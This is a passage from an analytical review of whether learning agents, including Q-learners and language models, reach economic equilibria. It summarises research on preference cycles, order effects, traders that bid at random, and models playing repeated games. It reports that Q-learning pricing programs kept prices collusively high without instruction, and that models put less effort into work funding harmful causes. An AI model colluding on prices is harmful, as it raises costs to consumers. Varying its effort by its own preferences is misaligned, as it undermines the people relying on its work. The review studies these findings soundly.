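Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested for such cycles by asking 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. Random choices would form a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The models' rate fell as they grew larger, to below 1 percent for the largest. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models develop coherent value systems as they grow.

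This conclusion depends partly on how they combined the answers. They asked about each pair in both orders and pooled the results. Suppose a model chooses A 95 percent of the time when A comes first, but only 9 percent when B comes first. On average it chooses A 52 percent of the time, and so appears to prefer A slightly, although the order almost entirely determines its choices. Pooling is reasonable if the model has no real preference and breaks ties in favour of the first option. But it can hide a strong effect of presentation, which a model with consistent criteria should not show.

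A model's choices can contain few cycles and still depend strongly on how the options are presented. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) studied choices among investments and found that between 95.7 and 100 percent of the sets of three it tested were free of cycles. Yet most of the models with public weights favoured the first option when two were nearly identical, and adding another option could change how a model chose between the original ones.

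Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, kept the results for the two orders of the options separate. Five models read pairs of short descriptions, each of a violation of a moral principle such as loyalty or sanctity, and judged which violation was worse. Each model judged 12 sets of pairs, covering seven principles. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's majority choices formed a ranking without cycles, which random choices among seven principles would do only about once in 400 times. But reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of cycles, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, physical harm dropped from worst to second least bad in Grok's ranking.

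When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a tidy moral ranking. For at least three of them, this ranking matched none of the individual sets. Writing out their reasoning first might have made the models more consistent, but all five answered without doing so.

The description of a scenario can affect a model's choices, as order can. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared how 30 models chose between sooner and later rewards under eight descriptions of the scenario. Some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points, while others barely changed. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) raised a similar doubt about surveys of models' cultural values, whose results may reflect the survey's design more than the model.

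Some inconsistency remains even when the wording and order stay fixed. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models on city populations, the half-lives of atoms, jokes, and dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the models' choices better than one ranking with random errors, though a single ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B on every task except jokes.

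This result conflicts with Mazeika and colleagues' less than it seems to. Chawla and colleagues rejected any single ranking whose random errors follow the same distribution for every item, but Mazeika and colleagues allowed some outcomes to have noisier values than others. Only a genuine cycle, like the one among the athlete, the executive and the old woman, contradicts both kinds of ranking. The models that Chawla and colleagues tested were also fairly small, and Mazeika and colleagues found more cycles in smaller models. Chawla and colleagues add that models behave "as if" several rankings generated their choices, but they do not propose a mechanism, so Elster would say that they have described the choices without explaining them.

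Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether models judge the gaps between values consistently, which matters for mixed strategies. They gave six models a description of a traveller or tenant and asked what that person would pay for each option, and what price difference would make the person indifferent between two options. A model that values one flight at 900 dollars and another at 700 should put that difference at 200. For flights, apartments and hotels, the two kinds of question gave persistently different values. The models were judging on someone else's behalf, so the result matters most for a program that bargains for a user.

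These failures need not prevent a model from playing an equilibrium. Like the bee with circular preferences among flowers, a model with an unstable view of loyalty and sanctity can still prefer three points to one. Sensitivity to presentation is more worrying, because reordering a game's rows or describing its payoffs in different words may change how the model plays but doesn't change the equilibrium.

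### What a language model aims at

A Q-learner's reward is its goal, but for a language model the training reward, the instruction in the prompt and the aim that best fits its behaviour can all differ. A researcher might, for example, take a model trained to give answers that people rate highly and tell it to earn as many points as possible in a bargaining game. If the model gives away points to seem fair, the instruction alone does not explain its behaviour, and the researcher does not know which payoffs to assign it.

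Measuring a model's preferences between outcomes does not solve this problem. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) worked out how each of seven models ranked outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4 percent of further choices. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking.

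A panel of other language models compared the results in pairs, without knowing what had been at stake. Work done for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, no better than chance. Work written after a plea to try hard beat work written without one 76.8 percent of the time, so the models that produced the work could have done better. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences need not act as incentives.

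The models may have treated the sponsor as fiction, but they did not entirely ignore what was at stake. When the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. In most games given to language models, the payoffs are points that the prompt tells the model to earn, so the model may pursue them only because it was told to. If the payoffs are instead outcomes that the model chooses in surveys, researchers cannot assume that it will play to get them.

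When capable models make mistakes, they may be pursuing a wrong goal or no stable goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to distinguish these by giving a model the same task many times. They divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a bias of 4 and no variance. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has no bias and a variance of 16. Both have an average squared error of 16, but only the first errs in a consistent direction. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance.

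Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more of its error came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent in their errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were equally or less coherent, though this trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance, but averaging is hard when an action cannot be undone. Hägele and colleagues expect advanced systems to fail more often through unpredictable accidents than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal.

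The evidence for that forecast is limited. Incoherence here describes only a model's errors, so a model that is right 99 times in 100 counts as highly incoherent if its few mistakes are scattered, even though it pursues its goal very well. The tasks had known right answers, and Hägele and colleagues did not think the training rewards for them were seriously mistaken. They warn that where developers reward the wrong thing, bias could dominate as models improve. Developers have since released much more capable models than those in the study.

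If a model consistently pursues an unexpected goal, a theorist can predict its play in a game by changing the payoffs to match that goal and calculating a new equilibrium. If its errors are scattered, no change of payoffs will account for them, and the theorist needs a model of mistakes such as quantal response equilibrium.

### How the two kinds of agent compare

| Assumption | Q-learner | Language model |
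|---|---|---|
| Conscious evaluation | Compares scores but has no model of consequences | Often writes out a comparison, which may leave out what drove the answer |
| Consistent criteria | No cycles within a state at any one moment | Few cycles in some tests, but wording and order can change the ranking |
| Clear goals | Yes, the reward that the designer chose | Instructions have strong effects; preferences between outcomes may have none |

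The main gaps in the evidence concern language models. Researchers still need to test whether changing a model's written reasoning changes its move in a game, and whether writing out reasoning makes its rankings less sensitive to order. They also need to test current models on long tasks in which the training reward and the instruction conflict.

Q-learners are currently a better test than language models of whether equilibrium requires conscious evaluation, because they have a clear goal and a consistent ranking and lack only the evaluation. If a language model doesn't reach an equilibrium, the reason could be that any of the three assumptions doesn't hold.

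## Simulated markets with simple and learned traders

In a simulated market, researchers decide what each trader can know, remember and calculate. Economists have tested traders that bid at random, and Q-learning algorithms that set prices against each other for hundreds of thousands of rounds. The random bidders come surprisingly close to one equilibrium prediction, while the more capable Q-learners end up far from the equilibrium of the single-round game they repeat.

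### Traders who bid at random

After the stock market crash of 1987, which many people blamed on computer trading, Shyam Sunder began teaching a course on trading programs at Carnegie Mellon University. As Sunder (2023) recounts in *The importance of structural rationality*, his students first traded an unnamed good by keyboard and then wrote programs to trade for them. They wanted to compete against a program of his, so he and Dan Gode wrote one whose strategy took a single line of code.

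The market was a continuous double auction with six buyers and six sellers. Each unit had a private value to its buyer or a private cost to its seller. One seller, for example, had a cost of 34 dollars for her first unit and 46 for her second. Buyers could bid and sellers could ask at any time. As soon as a bid and an ask met or crossed, the two traders exchanged a unit at the price of whichever offer was made first, and all other bids and asks lapsed.

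Economic theory predicts that such a market will reach its competitive equilibrium, the price at which sellers want to sell as many units as buyers want to buy. Here that price was between 82 and 86 dollars. Unlike Nash equilibrium, competitive equilibrium describes prices and trades, and does not require each bid to be a best reply to the others.

Gode and Sunder's sellers asked for a random price between their cost and 200 dollars, and their buyers bid a random amount between zero and their value. These traders never risked a loss, but they had no memory and did not learn or try to raise their profits. Prices still ended up near the equilibrium, and the traders made around 99 percent of the possible gains from trade, almost the same share as the students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this, but none of the many bugs they found changed the result.

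The 1993 study made comparisons across five patterns of supply and demand. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, reports that random traders who were allowed to make losses did clearly worse and that their prices did not converge.

The 99 percent figure measures how much of the possible gain from trade the market achieves. If a buyer values a unit at 100 dollars and a seller can supply it for 40, their trade creates a gain of 60 dollars whatever price they agree on, because the price only divides the gain between them. A market can therefore be highly efficient while its prices fluctuate, provided that the buyers who value the good most trade with the sellers who have the lowest costs.

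Gode and Sunder identified three ways a market can lose gains from trade: traders make trades at a loss, they fail to make profitable trades, or a trader who should have stayed out takes the place of one who should have traded. The rule against trading at a loss prevents the first, and repeated chances to bid make the second rare. The auction limits the third, because buyers who value the good more can bid higher and so tend to win.

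This last protection is imperfect. Suppose a seller has a unit that costs her nothing, one buyer values it at 1, and a large crowd of other buyers value it at 0.6. Everyone names a random price at once, and the highest bidder gets the unit if the bid is at least as high as the ask. Somebody in the crowd nearly always bids close to 0.6. The high-value buyer outbids the crowd and meets the ask in 32 percent of rounds. The crowd gets the unit in 36 percent, and in the rest nobody trades and everyone tries again. When a trade happens, the unit goes to the wrong buyer slightly more than half the time, and on average the market achieves only 79 percent of the possible gain. Sunder gives a minimum of about 80 percent for markets of this kind. If the high-value buyer learned to bid just above 0.6, most or all of the loss would disappear.

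### What the auction cannot do alone

Random traders also need favourable supply and demand for their average price to match the equilibrium. Cliff and Bruten showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that the average price can differ considerably from the equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric, and that the size of the difference can be predicted using simple probability.

For example, suppose ten sellers can each supply one unit at a cost of 50, and five buyers each value one unit at 150. At any price above 50, all ten sellers want to sell but only five can, so the equilibrium price is 50. Random sellers never sell for less than 50 and often sell for more, so their average price is above the equilibrium. If the market paired one buyer with one seller until they agreed, the average would be 100. Competition among the sellers lowers it, but not all the way to 50. The market is still fully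 efficient, because the sellers all have the same cost and the total gains don't depend on which five sell. If supply and demand instead mirror each other, prices above and below the equilibrium roughly cancel out.

Even when the average price among random traders is right, their individual prices vary widely. In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat report that the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people with some experience. It was 1.74 for programs that used past bids and asks to estimate how likely an offer was to succeed, then chose the offer with the highest expected gain. Random traders' prices tend to narrow towards the end of a period, when the units with the most to gain have already changed hands, but they spread out again when the next period starts with a fresh set of units. Gjerstad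 and Shachat say that nobody would call it convergence if one buyer at a grain exchange paid 624 dollars for a contract and the next paid 371.

They also dispute what causes the high efficiency. Gode and Sunder credited the rules of the market, and Sunder still regards the no-loss rule as almost indistinguishable from the budget limits that a market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat answer that an auctioneer can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but not from bidding more than the good is worth to her, because he does not know that value. The no-loss rule is therefore a constraint on the traders' behaviour and not a rule of the auction. This seems right, so "zero intelligence", Gode and Sunder's name for their traders, is slightly misleading. Each trader has a fixed value or cost for every unit and never bids above that value or asks below that cost. This is a small part of what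 Elster means by clear goals and conscious evaluation, but the high efficiency disappears without it.

*Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated Gode and Sunder's results and found that they depend crucially on a previously unnoticed assumption about the trading rules.

In one case, random traders predict human behaviour better than the equilibrium does. If a market's equilibrium price is 84 dollars, a ban on prices above 100 should in theory change nothing, since nobody needs to trade above 100. In experiments with people, however, such limits do affect trading, and Ladley reports that Gode and Sunder later reproduced five of seven such effects with random traders. One reason is that sellers who would have asked for anything up to 200 now ask for at most 100, so prices fall. A limit introduced only after a human market has settled does not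 affect prices, so people seem to start out somewhat like the random traders and then learn.

The auction and the no-loss rule together get most units to the buyers who value them most. Traders need to adapt to some extent for the price to stabilise, and for it to reach equilibrium when supply and demand are lopsided. The programs that Gjerstad and Shachat describe show that fairly simple learning can be enough.

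### Q-learners that keep prices high

Adaptation can also lead away from competition. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two Q-learners sell competing products to the same customers. Each unit cost 1 to make. If the sellers charged p₁ and p₂, the first seller's share of customers was

exp(4(2 − p₁)) / [exp(4(2 − p₁)) + exp(4(2 − p₂)) + 1]

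and the 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy nothing. A seller who raises her price therefore loses customers gradually, some to her rival and some altogether. The most important outcomes of a single period are as follows.

| What the sellers do | Price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|
| Both play the one-period Nash equilibrium | 1.47 | 0.22 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.92 | 0.34 |
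| One undercuts a rival who charges 1.92 | 1.66 | 0.41 for her, 0.20 for the rival |

The sellers could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below 1.47 to slightly above 1.92. Each remembered only the last pair of prices, so it had a table like the one described earlier, with 225 rows. Each gave profit in the next period 95 percent of the weight it gave profit now. The sellers chose prices at random at first, then experimented less and less. In the main example they still chose at random 37 percent of the time after 250,000 periods, and 3 percent after 850,000.

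A run ended when neither seller's favourite price in any row had changed for 100,000 periods. Runs lasted about 850,000 periods on average, which would be more than 2,300 years for a petrol station that changed its price once a day.

Calvano and colleagues measured how far profits rose from the Nash level towards the monopoly level. Profits rose 85 percent of the way in the main example, and 70 to 90 percent of the way across a wide range of learning rates and amounts of experimentation. With three sellers the figure fell to 64 percent, and with four to 56 percent. Nobody had told the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

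To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to undercut the other for one period and then let both follow their tables again. The rival cut its price in the next period. Over the next few periods, both sellers raised their prices to near the old level. In most cases, the seller that had undercut lost more in the price war than it had gained by undercutting.

The one-period equilibrium is a bad prediction here, but the sellers meet repeatedly, and the repeated game has other equilibria. Suppose both sellers charge 1.92 if they both charged 1.92 or both charged 1.47 in the last period, and otherwise charge 1.47. A seller who undercuts gains 0.07 immediately but loses 0.11 in the next period, when both charge 1.47. Nobody gains by breaking the rule in that period either, since 1.47 is the best reply to 1.47 and any other price would prolong the low prices. High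 prices are therefore an equilibrium of the repeated game, even for sellers who remember only one period.

The same rule also works with any price between 1.47 and 1.92, as the folk theorem implies. An economist who predicts "an equilibrium of the repeated game" therefore allows for anything from fierce competition to full monopoly, and almost any result that Calvano and colleagues could have reported would fit that prediction.

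### Punishment or incomplete learning

Calvano and colleagues concluded that the sellers had learned to punish price cuts. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel doubt this. They examined how the same algorithm works and saw no immediate reason for alarm. In their view, a high price at the end of a simulation does not by itself show that the programs have learned a strategy that would threaten competition.

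Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza described another way high prices can arise, called spontaneous coupling. It can happen even when learners don't remember what their rival did and so can't punish it. A prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 shows how this can work. In this example, two learners each keep a running estimate of the reward from each action. They ignore future rewards and give the latest reward a weight of 0.15 when updating an estimate. Both start with an estimate of 2.5 for defecting and 1.8 for cooperating.

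1. Both defect, because 2.5 is the higher estimate, and each earns only 1.
2. Their estimates for defecting fall to 2.28, 2.08, 1.92 and then 1.78.
3. That is below 1.8, so both switch to cooperating in the same round.
4. Each now earns 2, and the estimate for cooperating rises towards 2.

Neither learner can punish the other, because neither remembers the last round. They cooperate because similar experiences have led them to switch actions together. If one of them experiments, cooperation can break down, but further rounds of mutual defection may then restore it.

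The cause is that each learner updates only the estimate for the action it took. If it also calculated what the other action would have earned, as a player using regret matching does, it would find that defecting always earns 1 more. Banchio and Mantegazza found that coupling cannot arise if learners update their estimates for all actions at the same rate. Learners that see only the results of their own choices can return repeatedly to a dominated action, even though the replicator equation predicts that dominated strategies disappear in a prisoner's dilemma.

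Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin reached a related conclusion with programs that buy and sell stored electricity. The programs quickly settled on decisions that looked collusive, but Abada and Lambin argued that the cause could be poor exploration rather than sophistication. If a seller rarely tries a lower price, or tries one only while its rival is also experimenting, it may never learn how much undercutting would earn.

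The forced price cut in Calvano and colleagues' simulations is good evidence that the sellers responded to undercutting in a way that discouraged it. It is weaker evidence about how prices became high, because the response could have developed after prices rose for some other reason. The two explanations may apply to different programs. A program without memory cannot punish undercutting, so coupling or poor exploration must explain any high prices it sustains.

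The dispute matters for the equilibrium prediction. If the sellers have learned effective punishments, they may be playing an equilibrium of the repeated game. If they simply have not discovered that undercutting pays, they are not in equilibrium, and prices could fall as soon as one firm installs a better program.

### Which equilibrium learning favours

Since the repeated game has so many equilibria, a useful theory has to predict which one a given way of learning will reach. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) does this for a rule similar to Foster and Young's hypothesis testing, in which a player drops a belief about the others when their behaviour contradicts it. In Wang and Wu's rule, a firm occasionally tries another belief even when its current one passes the test, but it does so less often the better it is doing.

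This last feature determines the outcome. Suppose that a firm whose belief has just passed a test tries a new one with probability 0.01 raised to the power of its expected profit. With a profit of 1 it tries a new belief after one such test in 100, and with a profit of 2 after one in 10,000. An outcome that gives both firms 2 therefore lasts far longer than one that gives both 1. An outcome that gives one firm 3 and the other 1 is also short-lived, because the firm earning 1 keeps trying new beliefs. As such trials become rare, the firms spend nearly all their time at approximate equilibria in which the worse-off firm does as well as possible.

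Wang and Wu apply this to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. They assume that some combination of outputs would give every firm more than the one-period equilibrium does. They then prove that every outcome favoured in the long run gives even the worst-off firm more than the lowest one-period equilibrium profit, if four conditions hold:

- The firms remember enough past periods.
- They care enough about future profits.
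- They observe one another's output accurately enough.
- The settings of the learning rule are suitable.

If the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the most they could earn by all producing the same amount. This maximum is often the monopoly profit.

The proof uses a punishment much like the one for the two sellers. Firms restrict output until a firm appears to have cheated, and then produce the one-period equilibrium amounts for a fixed number of periods. The punishment has to last long enough for the lost profits to exceed the gain from cheating once, which is why memory matters. Producing the one-period equilibrium amounts in every period is also an equilibrium, but the learning rule moves away from it.

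This is a much more precise prediction than the folk theorem's, but it does not settle the dispute about Q-learners. Wang and Wu's firms know how output affects their profits, form beliefs about their rivals and calculate replies, so they come close to conscious evaluation in Elster's sense. They also have to update their beliefs at the same intervals and restart the game to collect data. The number of possible histories they must plan for grows quickly with memory, and exceeds 11 million for two firms that have 15 actions each and remember three periods. Because the theorem describes the limit in which exploration becomes extremely rare, the firms could take a very long time to reach the predicted outcome.

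### Retraining one agent

Researchers can test directly whether learned agents are in equilibrium by freezing all but one of them, retraining that one from scratch, and comparing its earnings before and after. In a Nash equilibrium, the retrained agent cannot earn more than it did before.

The test suits the pricing dispute well. If a frozen rival charges 1.92 whatever happens, the retrained seller will learn to charge about 1.66, and its profit will rise from 0.34 to 0.41, an increase of about 22 percent. If the frozen rival punishes price cuts effectively, the retrained seller will gain nothing. For small Q-learners, researchers can calculate the best possible reply instead of searching for it, because freezing the rival's table leaves only one decision-maker. Calvano and colleagues did this and found that many, but not all, of their pairs of sellers had reached an equilibrium.

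*Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues, 2026) applies retraining to larger programs in a game about forming opinions. Up to 1,000 agents, each controlled by a neural network, try to work out which of two answers is true. Some receive a noisy hint, and all can see the guesses of their neighbours in a social network. An agent earns 0.1 for a correct guess, loses 0.2 for a wrong one, and gets nothing for waiting. It earns or loses similar amounts by agreeing or disagreeing with its neighbours, and the researchers vary how much correctness and agreement each count.

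Seier and colleagues retrained three randomly chosen agents, one at a time. When the truth counted for a lot, the agents' rewards rose by up to 20 percent on average, so the population had not reached a Nash equilibrium, although its behaviour had become stable. They do not find this surprising, since even learning rules that eliminate regret guarantee only a coarse correlated equilibrium. Predictions about such agents therefore need to allow for the possibility that play settles where individuals could still do considerably better.

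Part of the gain may come from giving each retrained agent its own new set of parameters, rather than from a flaw in the original learning. In the original training, all the agents shared one network, which used an identity number to distinguish them. Three agents are also a small sample. If retraining had produced no gain, the result would have been harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the agent was already playing a best reply or that the training had failed to find a better one.

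## Language models in games and negotiations

A Q-learner learns a game by playing it many thousands of times. A language model given the rules can make a sensible move in the first round, but its training data probably included textbooks that give the solution. If it plays an equilibrium, it may have worked out the answer or merely recalled it. Results also date quickly, because developers replace their models within months and a finding about one model may not hold for its successor.

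### Taking turns and holding grudges

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023; later version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 144 games with two players and two actions per player, played for ten rounds each. The models did well in games of the prisoner's dilemma type, where self-interest is rewarded, but badly in games where both players had to settle on an option that one of them liked less.

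In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 mostly defected. It never cooperated again with an opponent that defected once and then cooperated in every later round. When the researchers told GPT-4 beforehand that the opponent would do this, it defected in all ten rounds. Backward induction predicts constant defection in a game of known length, and defecting is also the best reply to an opponent that will cooperate regardless. But when the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it forgave more readily, as people do, and started cooperating again in round three. The possibility of mistakes doesn't change the prediction, because defecting still gives a higher payoff in the last round and therefore in every earlier one. So GPT-4 probably didn't reach the predicted behaviour by backward induction.

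The coordination game that Akata and colleagues examined most closely is the Battle of the Sexes. Suppose a couple can go to the ballet or a football match, and they have different favourites. Each gets 2 points if they go together to their own favourite, 1 if they go together to the other's, and nothing if they go alone. If they take turns, each averages 1.5. If one partner alternates but the other always chooses their own favourite, the one who never switches gets 2 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 1.

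GPT-4 failed to coordinate with a partner that alternated between options, although it could predict the partner's moves. It coordinated better when the researchers asked it to write down a prediction before choosing. So GPT-4 had the information it needed to find a best reply, but often did not use it without this prompt.

The chance that a match will continue should also affect whether players cooperate. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which each match had a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of ending after each round. Players got 3 each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got nothing.

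Suppose two players cooperate until one of them defects, and then defect for good. A player who defects gains 2 at once and loses 2 in every later round. If another round follows with probability δ, the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so cooperating is worthwhile if

2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2

which means that δ must be at least 1/2. Steady cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium when matches end with a probability of 10 or 25 percent, but not when they end with a probability of 75 percent. (The matches also had a limit of 30 rounds, which few of them reached.)

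Each tournament began with 24 agents. Most followed classic strategies such as tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The others were language models, including gpt-4o-mini and gemini-2.5-flash. After each phase, high-scoring strategies gained copies at the expense of the rest. Google's Gemini models adjusted to the conditions and exploited overly trusting opponents. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative, which was disastrous in hostile populations. In one tournament, Gemini drove out OpenAI's model and all but one of its other rivals. The population thus changed partly because selection removed a model that had not adapted by itself.

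Payne and Alloui-Cros also collected nearly 32,000 written explanations of moves, in which the models often discussed how long the match might last and what strategy the opponent seemed to be using. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that this reasoning was integral to the decisions, because the models could not have looked up the answer for such unfamiliar tournaments. Altering the reasoning and checking whether the move changes would provide stronger evidence.

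A model's reasoning could cover the right factors and still lead to a bad choice. In one match with a 25 percent chance of ending after each round, Gemini favoured short-term points in its explanation because the match might end soon and the opponent would probably defect again. The opponent was playing a generous form of tit for tat that forgives one defection in ten, so it had defected only because Gemini had. If Gemini's last move was a defection, defecting for the rest of the match would earn it about 5.6 points on average, while returning to cooperation would earn about 9.3.

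### Disguised and altered games

Researchers often disguise famous games to keep models from recognising them. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the two actions blue and yellow and never mentions prisoners, and *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) renames rock, paper and scissors. But a model might still recognise a game from its payoffs, so a better test changes the payoffs to make the textbook answer wrong.

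Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, compared twelve models with public weights, the largest of them Qwen3-32B, with people. In an ordinary ten-round prisoner's dilemma, people cooperate between 20 and 50 percent of the time. Ten of the models cooperated at least 73 percent of the time and the other two at most 7 percent, so none fell within the human range.

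The two models that rarely cooperated also played a public goods game, which gives a further test of whether they had found the equilibrium. Each of four players starts a round with 20 points and can put any number of them into a common pool. Each player then receives 0.4 points for every point in the pool. A contributor therefore loses 0.6 on each point contributed, so contributing is dominated, just as cooperating is in a single prisoner's dilemma.

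| | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Contribution in the last round of the public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium for selfish players | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| People | 20 to 50 percent | 15 percent |
| Qwen3-4B | 0 percent | 100 percent |
| Qwen3-32B | 95 percent | 0 percent |

Each of the two models matched the equilibrium in one game and did nearly the opposite in the other. A researcher who tested only one game would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the model plays in general.

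Models also reacted to details that do not affect the equilibrium. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) multiplied all the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma by the same number, which does not change any best reply. Models defected more when the payoffs were a tenth of their usual size, and Mistral Large defected more when they were larger.

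An instruction to reason step by step had an even bigger effect on one model, Qwen3-8B, which always cooperated without the instruction and almost never did with it. In this case, prompting a model to compare its options explicitly did move it to the equilibrium.

Bin Tareaf's most informative test compared two versions of the ultimatum game. In the ordinary version, a responder who refuses an offer gets nothing, so accepting is always better. In the altered version, a responder who refuses gets 40 points out of 100, so she should refuse anything below 40. Bin Tareaf showed each model the same series of offers, from 10 to 50, in both versions.

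Only R1-Distill, a small model trained to reason, set the right threshold. It refused offers of 10 to 37 more than 95 percent of the time and accepted 40 and above. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points. Its threshold was close to the one people usually apply in the ordinary game, about a third of the total, so it may have been repeating a familiar result.

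Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions of the game, even when accepting gave it 10 points and refusing would have given it 40. Its choices in the ordinary game matched what backward induction predicts for a responder, but its choices in the altered game showed that it was not responding to the payoffs. This illustrates Elster's complaint about "as if" explanations, because a model of a selfish maximiser fitted Qwen3-8B's behaviour in the ordinary game but not in the altered one.

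Some models also played a different game as if it were the textbook prisoner's dilemma. When Bin Tareaf changed the dilemma's payoffs so that cooperating was always better, three of ten models still defected in the last round.

Most of these models were small, and Bin Tareaf switched off the optional reasoning of the Qwen3 models. The results therefore provide little evidence about leading models that reason at length. R1-Distill's success suggests that such models might do better, but one model is not enough to show that training in reasoning caused that success.

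Models had less trouble coordinating when they did not need to take turns. Bin Tareaf repeatedly paired 24 copies of a model at random and rewarded them for choosing the same name from a list of ten. Any of the ten names could become the convention. For ten of the twelve models, the copies agreed on one in at least 90 percent of runs. All copies had seen the names in the same order, which could have helped them agree, so Bin Tareaf then gave each copy its own order. Seven of the eight models tested this way still always reached agreement, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Copies of the same model seem to have shared a preference for certain names, much as people trying to pick the same number often pick 1. Models from different developers might not share such preferences.

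### When reasoning agents should approach equilibrium

Such mixed results leave open whether models would reach equilibrium if they had enough time to learn about each other. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that agents with two abilities will approach a Nash equilibrium in a wide class of endlessly repeated games. "Zero-shot" means that nobody trains them for the game first. The two abilities are these:

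1. Bayesian updating. The agent holds beliefs about the others' strategies and revises them by the rules of probability as play goes on.
2. Learning to reply well. After some point, the agent's plan for the rest of the game is nearly a best reply to its beliefs, at least in the situations that actually arise.

Kalai and Lehrer's perfectly rational learners also updated their beliefs, but they had to choose an exact best reply every time. Kang drops this requirement because language models choose their words partly at random. He treats a model as an agent that randomly draws one hypothesis about its opponent, weighted by how probable it considers each one, and then plays a best reply as if that hypothesis were true.

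Suppose such an agent is 90 percent sure that its opponent plays tit for tat and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it always defects. One time in ten, the agent will act on the less likely hypothesis. Kang shows that, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, its expected loss by its own beliefs is at most the chance that two separate draws would differ. Here that is

1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18

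Once the agent is 99 percent sure which strategy it faces, the limit falls to about 0.02. The randomness therefore does less harm as the agent learns.

The theorem is that if every player has both abilities, and nobody's beliefs rule out what actually happens, play eventually comes arbitrarily close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. It does not establish how long this takes or which equilibrium the players approach. Kang also proves that simpler agents, which predict only the opponent's next move and reply to it, approach an equilibrium of the single-round game under similar conditions. These agents may not find the cooperative equilibria that depend on later rewards and punishments.

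The theorem excludes games like rock-paper-scissors and the unequal pennies game. In the pennies game, a row player who commits to heads or tails gets nothing once the column player responds, but she can get 3/4 by mixing. Kang's assumptions rule out games in which every player is in this position. The proof therefore does not show that learners reach the predicted mixing frequencies, which are the hardest for them to reach.

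The condition on beliefs is also demanding. When agents draw from a finite list of strategies, the list has to include the one the opponent is using. A list can meet this condition even if the opponent is also learning because, as Kang points out, a complete plan, including how the opponent will react to everything it learns, is a single fixed strategy. But a short list of simple rules such as tit for tat will rarely contain such a plan.

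Kang tested the theory with Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small model, which played against a copy of itself in five games, including a prisoner's dilemma, the Battle of the Sexes and a contest between two firms over price promotions. Each match lasted at least 200 rounds. Kang compared three ways of choosing a move and measured how often play in rounds 190 to 200 matched an equilibrium.

| What counted as success | Model answers directly | Model predicts the next move first | Model picks a likely strategy and a program plans the reply |
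|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium play | 100 percent in four games, 0 in one | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| One particular cooperative equilibrium | 0 percent | 0 percent | 99.5 to 100 percent |
| The same cooperative equilibrium, with payoffs the model had to learn | 0 to 10 percent | 0 to 15 percent | 73 to 79 percent |

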